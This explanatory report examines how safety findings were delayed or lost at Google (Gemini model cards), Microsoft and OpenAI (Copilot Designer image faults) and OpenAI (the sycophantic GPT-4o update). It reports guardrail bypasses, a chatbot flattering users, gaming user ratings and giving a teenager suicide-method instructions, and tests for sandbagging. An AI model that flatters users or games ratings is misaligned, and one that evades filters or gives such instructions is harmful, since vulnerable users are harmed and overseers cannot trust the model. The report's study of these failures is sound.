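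But Google did not say when the council met or when staff ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. It said its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, it assumes the models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro did stay below the critical levels, but it still set off the cybersecurity alert. If the council had the new test results, Google was late only in telling the public, but if it had only the older ones, it approved the release without knowing about the alert.

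A model card published after a release can't change the decision to release, but it can still help customers choose a model and help reviewers assess the next version. If staff have to publish their results on launch day, they also have to finish the tests by then.

### The complaint from British parliamentarians

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other developers had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. The companies had promised to assess risks, to be open about how they did so, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played. In an open letter, the parliamentarians said Google had published a "minimal" model card without "any substantive detail about external evaluations". They also objected, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), that Google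 would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing. They asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned in TIME of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outsiders, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5. But *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports that the company told TIME it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. Any findings from the institute could therefore have influenced only later versions.

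Google's defence is strongest on timing, because the commitments set no deadline for publishing a model's test results. The parliamentarians' timetable would have set one. The defence is weaker on outside testing, because Google had promised to explain what part outsiders played and could have given a plain answer about the institute with little trouble.

### Documentation of the 2026 models

Google has since published its safety documents more promptly. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro, a model card and a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026 as a "preview", but this time that label did not delay the model card. TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* already cited it.

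The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) was prompt but incomplete. It gave results for five areas of severe risk. On a set of AI research tasks, for example, the model scored 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the card referred readers to the older model's card for known limitations, safety policies and safeguards. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complained that Google had offered only a quick summary of its frontier tests. That is a little harsh, since the card did include scores, but Google said the research score was below the alert threshold without giving the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

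Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index also lists cards for smaller models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and Gemini 3.6 Flash in July. It dates each card by its latest update, so readers can't tell from it whether the first version came out on launch day.

Google wrote far more for its next major model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is over 90 pages long and has sections on independent outside testing, the risk of losing control of the model, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them.

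Some customers had Argon before its safety report came out. On 30 September 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model would be "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that the first users were a select group of cybersecurity defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described their access as free of the usual guardrails. Google published the safety report in October, as well as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), dated the 13th. A limited release to vetted users is much easier to defend than the free public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model still went out with fewer safeguards than usual about two weeks before outsiders could read Google's case for its safety.

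Google releases new models so quickly that, with such a delay of even a few weeks, a report may describe a model that customers are already replacing. Google announced a stronger model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and had made it generally available by 10 November, four weeks after the post on Argon's safety (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

### Points of loss

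If Gennai's account of Bard is right, senior leaders read an expanded list of risks, decided that other considerations outweighed the warning, and chose a limited launch. If the anonymous accounts are right, part of the finding also failed to reach them, because the list omitted the reviewers' recommendation and rated the risks as less severe, though the leaders may have heard about the recommendation some other way. To settle this, outsiders would need both versions of the evaluation and a record of what the leaders had read.

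Google did not get safety knowledge about Gemini 2.5 Pro to people outside the company in time. Developers who built on the model in its first three weeks had no model card, a document that Mitchell and colleagues designed for readers like them. Nobody has identified a warning that the council missed or overruled, so the evidence is too thin to say that knowledge was lost at any particular point inside the company. The dates of the cybersecurity tests and the council's decision would show whether the council knew about the alert when it approved the release.

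## A fault report passed between Microsoft and OpenAI: Copilot Designer, 2023 to 2024

Google trained Bard's model, built the product and employed the reviewers, so it was clear which company had to respond to their evaluation. Responsibility is harder to place when one company trains a model and another builds the product. Microsoft's Copilot Designer generated images from written requests using DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had trained. Each company put its own safeguards around the model, OpenAI in ChatGPT and Microsoft in Copilot Designer.

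Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, began reporting faults in these images in December 2023. He did not work on Copilot, according to OODA Loop's extract from a CNBC report, and tested the product on his own initiative. Most of the evidence comes from his letters, collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), and from the companies' statements to journalists.

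### Warnings in the autumn of 2023

Microsoft launched Copilot Designer in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator and began using DALL-E 3 in it around the start of October. Within about a week, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) reported that users of the message board 4chan were making antisemitic propaganda with it. Microsoft told Bellingcat that it was adding guardrails and filters. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3." So OpenAI was already treating the product's safeguards as Microsoft's job two months before Microsoft sent Jones to OpenAI.

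The same month, a Canadian artist, Josh McDuffie, found wording that made the product depict people, including politicians, with gruesome injuries. He submitted it to Microsoft's AI bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Microsoft rejected the report because the flaw did not count as a security vulnerability, and rejected it again when he described the problem differently. Geoffrey Fowler, who reported this in The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), submitted the same wording and got the same rejection. He also filled in Bing's form for reporting problem images. After a week without a reply, he telephoned Microsoft's chief communications officer. On 27 November Microsoft conceded that "there is more we could have done" and said it was reviewing its process.

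Fowler found that OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked McDuffie's request. The difference very probably came from the safeguards around the model, which Microsoft could change without OpenAI's help.

### From Microsoft to OpenAI and back

Jones reported two kinds of fault. One was a vulnerability that let users get around some of the guardrails and produce violent, disturbing images. The other was that harmless requests sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women. He also complained of pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, underage drinking and drug use, and demonic imagery linked to abortion. CNBC's journalists later recreated these scenes, so this part of his account has independent support.

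Jones told his managers about the vulnerability on 1 December 2023, and they told him to enter it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The reply, which Jones gave to GeekWire, came the same day. According to the reply, the security staff monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts for cyber threats, his report did not seem to affect either, and he should try OpenAI's website. It ended with "I am proceeding with case closure." Microsoft later confirmed that it had pointed him to OpenAI because his report "concerned an OpenAI product".

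Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December and got no answer. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn, urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL-E 3. He told his managers about it, partly because Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post immediately, and that an explanation would follow by email. Jones deleted it, but he says that the explanation never came and that in March he still didn't know whether Microsoft had given the directors his letter. A company may have good reason to keep an unrepaired vulnerability private, but Jones's letter did not describe how to exploit it.

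On 30 January 2024 he wrote to Washington State's two senators, a member of the House of Representatives and the state's attorney general. Explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online the week before, and the news site 404 Media had linked a group that made such images to Microsoft Designer, another product that used DALL-E 3. Microsoft said the origin of the pictures was unclear but that it had strengthened its safeguards "out of extreme caution".

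### The dispute over the filters

Microsoft replied to the January letter that it had investigated Jones's report and found that his methods "did not bypass our safety filters" in its image products. OpenAI said it had investigated the report as soon as it received it and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems either. Jones had written in mid-December that the vulnerability was still open.

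The companies gave no test results and Jones's letters do not describe the technique, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Both sides could be partly right. Jones claimed to have bypassed only "some" of the safeguards, and OpenAI said it checked every image again before showing it to the user. A request might therefore get past one filter and produce an image that another filter stopped. But this would not explain the disturbing images that Jones said he could make.

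The companies' denial does not apply to harmful pictures that came from harmless requests, since those users were not trying to bypass anything. OpenAI had already disclosed this risk. Its DALL-E 3 system card, published on 3 October 2023, warned that innocent requests to an early version could occasionally produce suggestive images, particularly of women. Microsoft could have used that warning to test its own product before Jones reported anything.

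Jones told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that the "core issue" was OpenAI's model but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he saw in Copilot Designer. Microsoft could therefore have reduced those faults by improving its own product's safeguards while OpenAI worked on the model. This weakens Jones's earlier demand that OpenAI withdraw DALL-E 3 everywhere and, at least for these faults, Microsoft's reason for referring him to OpenAI.

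### Letters to the regulator and the board

On 14 February, Jones asked Microsoft in an internal post to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily. The post received more than 70,000 views. He also met senior managers responsible for the product. When Microsoft would not withdraw it, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He wrote that Microsoft did neither.

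Jones had meanwhile sent several reports to the Office of Responsible AI, the department that oversees Microsoft's rules for AI. Its email address forwarded messages to five employees, and senders received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the product's staff did not receive the reports people sent to the office about their products. Only Jones has described this conversation publicly. If he understood the leader correctly, concerns sent through Microsoft's dedicated channel did not reach the people who could fix the problems.

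On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and to the public policy committee of Microsoft's board. He asked the board for independent investigations of the deleted post, the marketing of products with known risks, and the company's system for reporting AI incidents. He included a link to more than 200 examples of worrying images. The commission confirmed receiving his letter and declined to comment further. Microsoft thanked him for his testing and said, as it had in January, that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels".

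Within two days, Microsoft had blocked several of the requests described in the press reports, including those for children with assault rifles, and had added a warning that users who repeatedly broke the rules could lose their access. Violent scenes and copyright problems remained, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Neowin reported that a spokesperson had told CNBC that Microsoft was "putting additional controls in place".

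The timing strongly suggests that publicity led within two days to repairs that Jones had not secured internally. Some of the repairs were evidently quick to make. They may also have been easy to get around, since a filter that blocks a particular phrase can miss a rewording. After Microsoft blocked McDuffie's original request the previous autumn, Fowler found that changing a few words still produced images of people with injuries.

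### A fault in the combination

The unwanted pictures came from DALL-E 3 running behind Microsoft's safeguards. Microsoft's security staff could truthfully tell Jones that nobody had broken into the company's network, and OpenAI could say, if its tests were sound, that the technique failed against its own systems. Neither answer established whether Copilot Designer was safe for its users. Jones also had no obvious way to take the faults to the companies' joint safety board, because the board reviewed models before release and he found the faults afterwards.

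It was reasonable to tell OpenAI, because only OpenAI could retrain the model, and a repair there would help every product that used it. But Microsoft could add filters, warn users or take the product offline without waiting for a retrained model. Both companies needed the report, and Microsoft needed to keep its own case open until somebody had retested the product.

| Step | What happened | What should have happened |
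|---|---|---|
| Intake | Security staff closed the case the same day because they saw no threat to Microsoft's network or accounts. | Staff give the report a number and pass it to Copilot Designer's product team. |
| Contact with OpenAI | Microsoft told Jones to use OpenAI's website. A senior product leader also passed on his feedback, according to Microsoft. | A named Microsoft employee sends the report to a named counterpart at OpenAI. |
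| Testing | Each company said the technique did not defeat its own safeguards. | Microsoft tests the whole product, including with harmless requests, while OpenAI tests the model. |
| Decision | Jones argued for withdrawal with several departments in turn. | The executive responsible for the product sees the results and records a decision to repair, warn, withdraw or accept the risk. |
| Reply | Jones heard nothing from OpenAI. | He learns the result and can challenge it before Microsoft closes the case. |

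Microsoft did not say when its product leader contacted OpenAI. If this happened in December, the companies may have examined the report promptly but failed to tell Jones. That would still have been a serious omission, because he could not know whether they were investigating his report or ignoring it, and their silence led him to publish.

### The route through Microsoft's AI red team

Microsoft also had a team whose job was to find such faults, the AI Red Team, founded in 2018. By October 2024 it had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this work and recommends testing whole products as well as models, because an attack that works on a model may fail against the finished product, and a product can have weaknesses that its model lacks. The team also tests products as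 ordinary users would, and considers harmful content that appears by accident probably worse than the same content obtained through a deliberate attack. Both points fit Jones's case closely.

The red team is "tasked only with identifying risks", while the product teams have the resources to reduce them. This division makes sense because product engineers know their own software and testers should not evaluate their own fixes. But every finding then depends on a handoff to people who also have a product to deliver.

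In one case study, the red team found that a video-processing service relied on an outdated component that an attacker might use to reach internal systems. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another case study, the team tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for people in various jobs without specifying their gender. They generated 50 images for each request and labelled them by hand, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how biased the results were or whether anybody changed the product.

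Findings about harmful images are harder to act on than security flaws. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw and agree on how serious it is. An image generator may produce a harmful picture only occasionally, for reasons nobody understands, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. In 2023, the bug bounty and Report It Now also favored security flaws. Microsoft had developed channels for reporting intrusions through its long experience with software security, and staff used the definitions from those channels to turn away reports about pictures.

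Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the practice and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company could answer that criticism better if it published what it did about its red team's findings.

### Can an open finding stop a release?

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes central reviews that check, before release, whether teams have dealt with a product's risks. Staff carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Checking products before release implies that reviewers can hold them back. But in its account of these reviews, Microsoft states no general rule that an unresolved red-team finding blocks a launch, and doesn't explain who decides if the red team and the product team disagree. It does give one example of a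 launch-blocking test, in which the staff behind a customer-service agent on its website halt deployment if automated test results fall below a set standard.

Microsoft would probably handle the intake of a report like Jones's better today. It now grades the severity of harmful content as well as security flaws, and it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns. Its Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. It classed 13% of cases as harm from AI, 28% as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm". The figures do not include how many reports led to a repair or how long the repairs took.

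Microsoft has also reduced its dependence on OpenAI for images. In 2026 it added its own model, MAI-Image-2, to Bing Image Creator. It had tested the previous version, MAI-Image-1, without safeguards and then with them, and made the filters stricter for pictures of children even though this blocked some harmless requests. Findings from the product can now go to model developers in the same company.

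That does not help with products that run on a partner's model. Microsoft's rules now have a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications, under which staff report problems to the original developer where appropriate. But Copilot Designer was Microsoft's own application built on another company's model, so the separate chapter for Microsoft's own products would probably apply.

### Where the report was lost

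In December 2023 Jones's finding did not reach anyone with both the duty and the power to act on it. The security staff who closed his case were responsible for network threats, and OpenAI could not change Microsoft's filters. The managers of Copilot Designer had that power, and Jones eventually met them, though he did not say when. If his account is right, they then knew about the faults and kept the product on the market without the warnings he proposed. From that meeting on, other considerations outweighed the finding, and a better reporting system alone would not have changed the result.

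## ChatGPT's flattering update and the research on emotional reliance, 2020 to 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users excessively. Its own researchers had just studied how people become emotionally attached to the chatbot, and some of its staff had raised similar worries five years earlier. Unlike Shane Jones's report about Microsoft's image generator, this knowledge did not have to pass from one company to another.

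Most of the evidence comes from two accounts. OpenAI published its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, a week after releasing the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a longer history in The New York Times that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

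### Replika and the 2021 rule

By 2020 outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model, and one of these products was Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. The app grew quickly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, said that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

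Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of its answers gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content".

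The ban on sexual content covered only part of what the researchers had found. It did nothing about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to someone with an eating disorder, or one that a lonely person comes to depend on without any romance. Krueger said in 2025 that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after the harm had become public, and may have remembered the warnings as clearer than they were. But she ran her tests years before ChatGPT existed, and Adler's recollection supports hers.

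### The studies of emotional use

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated advanced voice mode, which let people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during the live demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers with early access said "thank you" to it more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. These reactions prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. Some of its safety researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab, which had expertise in how people interact with computers.

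Half of the project studied ordinary use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each using a language model to detect one sign of emotional use. Some checked the user's messages for signs such as loneliness or a request for support, and others checked the chatbot's messages for signs such as pet names. The researchers ran the classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so that no employee had to read them. They also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

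Most power users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average over all users would therefore have hidden most of what the researchers were looking for. In the survey, power users were slightly more likely than other users to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of each group did.

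The other half was an experiment. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

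On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The link with dependence was the strongest. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those using either voice did slightly better than those using text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries simplified this finding, writing that voice mode made no difference.

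The trial can't show that heavy use made anyone lonely. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT, but the participants decided how long to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, whereas some of the people who later came to harm talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

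Even so, the finding was awkward for a product team, because the people who used ChatGPT most, whom a manager might count as its most satisfied customers, were on average doing worst. Phang and colleagues also described a risk they called social reward hacking, in which an AI exploits human social cues, for example through sycophancy, to raise its ratings from users. Fang and colleagues dated their paper 25 March 2025, and one month later OpenAI released an update it had trained partly on users' ratings.

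### How a new reward signal weakened an old one

OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT by training it further. The model first learns from examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes replies to many prompts, and software scores each reply using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The weight given to each signal therefore shapes the model's behaviour.

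The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. It also included newer data and changes to the chatbot's memory. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

In an invented example, a user asks whether she should spend her savings on opening a restaurant, and the model writes a candid reply and a flattering one. The older signal scores the candid reply at 0.8 and the flattering one at 0.5. Because users prefer flattery, the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the older signal is weighted at 70% and the thumbs signal at 30%, the candid reply scores 0.68 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) and the flattering one 0.62. The candid reply still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.06.

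Suppose engineers also improve the model's memory. The flattering reply can now mention the user's years of cooking for friends, which makes it look more helpful, so its score on the older signal rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Training setup | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Which wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| With the thumbs signal | 0.68 | 0.62 | Candid |
| With better memory | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
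| With both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen nothing wrong. With both in place, the flattering reply scores only 0.01 higher, but training repeats the comparison over many replies and pushes the model toward flattery each time.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that a model trained on several rewards will improve on whichever is easiest to raise. Flattery is an easy way to get a thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are always rating answers to their own prompts.

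### Four kinds of check

OpenAI described four kinds of check that an update had to go through before release:

- Offline evaluations: staff run the model on fixed sets of questions that test mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Spot checks: experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations: staff test mainly whether a malicious user could get the model to cause direct harm. They also test its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models, they add red-teaming and tests for catastrophic abilities.
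- Small A/B tests: staff compare customers' ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those results mostly to track progress. Because the blocking tests dealt mainly with users who meant harm, they were poorly suited to catching a fault that would harm ordinary users asking for advice.

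None of the four checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot copies the user's tone or views, but the company wrote in its postmortem that these efforts "haven't yet become part of the deployment process".

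### The decision and the rollback

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One candidate, which staff came to call HH, did best in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and said that HH felt off. A member of the team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's leaders chose to go by HH's good scores rather than the testers' judgement.

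The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced that OpenAI had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. Four former government technologists collected some of the users' examples in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). In one, a user who said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls got the reply "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

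OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend and decided on Sunday to withdraw HH. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the Times agree that testers had misgivings and that the company launched anyway because users in the A/B test liked the new version. They differ on how specific the misgivings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style and others thought the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss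 sycophancy.

This matters because a vague unease is easier to dismiss than a specific fault. Both versions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but reported only a general impression to the decision-makers, leaving out part of the warning. The Slack messages would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

The accounts also seem to differ on what "positive signals" meant. OpenAI included usage patterns in its general description of A/B tests, but explained the decision by writing only that users had liked the model. The employees added that HH brought people back more often. This return rate had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. If a higher return rate counted in HH's favour, the launch decision rewarded a kind of behaviour that OpenAI's researchers had linked to worse outcomes among the heaviest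 users.

Lambert thinks the update was a training and testing error, and that people are too ready to see malice in it. He writes that researchers habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that the people who train models' behaviour at several companies told him they weren't considering user retention at all. This is compatible with the Times account. The people training a model may never think about retention, but if their colleagues then pick the candidate that brings users back most often, the product will still shift toward retention.

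A third difference is that the postmortem does not mention an earlier warning. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants to investigate. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". The messages arrived a month before the HH update, but leaders could not have known from them how many users were affected.

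### The restored version and the lawsuits

The version that OpenAI restored, released in late March and known to staff as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In the postmortem, OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". That was true compared with HH, but readers could easily have concluded that the problem was over. OpenAI did adjust GG's system prompt, although its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that such changes affect a model less than further training does.

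The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill without it.

One of those who died was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. He started talking to it about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested that he call a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and in its last messages gave him instructions on a method. These conversations began before OpenAI released HH, so withdrawing HH could not have fixed everything that had gone wrong.

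His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and its *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the weaknesses it was working on. By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. Internal messages and sworn testimony from these suits may eventually show more about who knew of the risk than either published account does.

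### What became of the promises

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In its later postmortem, the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, build better tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

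OpenAI addressed sycophancy first. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). This result alone is not very strong evidence, because a model can learn to satisfy the kind of scoring used to train it. OpenAI's early measurements on real conversations are more convincing, with sycophancy 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

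OpenAI took longer to develop a test for emotional reliance, and was still working on reliable benchmarks when it released GPT-5. By October it had a test, which it ran on both the August version of ChatGPT's default model and an updated version from 3 October. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.507 for the August version and 0.976 for the update, where 1 is perfect. The August score shows that OpenAI had released a model with a weakness it could not yet measure. It does not mean that half of all replies were harmful, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly.

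On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The announcement came seven months after the paper by Fang and colleagues and about five years after Krueger's experiments. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the new safeguards. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI had also described plans to pass conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering.

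Some outside evidence supports these claims of progress. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory behind the earlier studies also found the new model much improved in simulated crises. But it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, a problem close to the one the laboratory had originally studied with OpenAI.

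OpenAI kept testing for these problems in 2026. In May, it tested GPT-5.5 Instant in long simulated conversations, including some about emotional reliance. These conversations change according to the model's replies, so they can expose faults that a single question would miss. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported emotional reliance scores for its reasoning models: 0.857 for GPT-5.1, 0.953 for GPT-5.2, 0.985 for GPT-5.4, 0.915 for GPT-5.5 and 0.953 for the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores for the older models come from recent versions, so they may not match what staff saw at launch. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a separate emotional reliance test for users under 18, on which Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

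The research has therefore become part of the release process, but OpenAI has not published a score below which it would withhold a model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.856 on the July test for self-harm, lower than the four older models in the comparison, so a worse score evidently did not automatically block its launch. Releasing it may have been reasonable, since the test is deliberately hard and OpenAI expected fewer bad replies about mental health in ordinary use. The July card also has no separate section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the gains of 2025 have lasted.

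In July 2025, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification of them. The later system cards partly address the first complaint, but published scores cannot show whether executives now listen when a tester says that a model feels wrong.

### Do some faults appear only in wide use?

OpenAI argued in the postmortem that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone. Its later figures lend some support to this argument. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about 15 such people, probably too few to affect the averages. Attachment also develops over weeks, while an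 A/B test may last only days.

The argument is much weaker as a defence of HH. The testers noticed its manner before the release, and the public noticed within hours. OpenAI learned from wide use how strongly people objected, but it already had evidence of the fault. The researchers needed only 981 people and 28 days to find the pattern among heavy users.

OpenAI has since found a way to simulate wide use of a model before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations from users who allowed this, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and counted how many of the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. Staff can look for rare faults this way without exposing users to them. But the method tests only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how a person changes after talking to the new model every day for a month. To learn that before a release, OpenAI would need another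 long trial, which could delay every update by weeks.

### The usage target of October 2025

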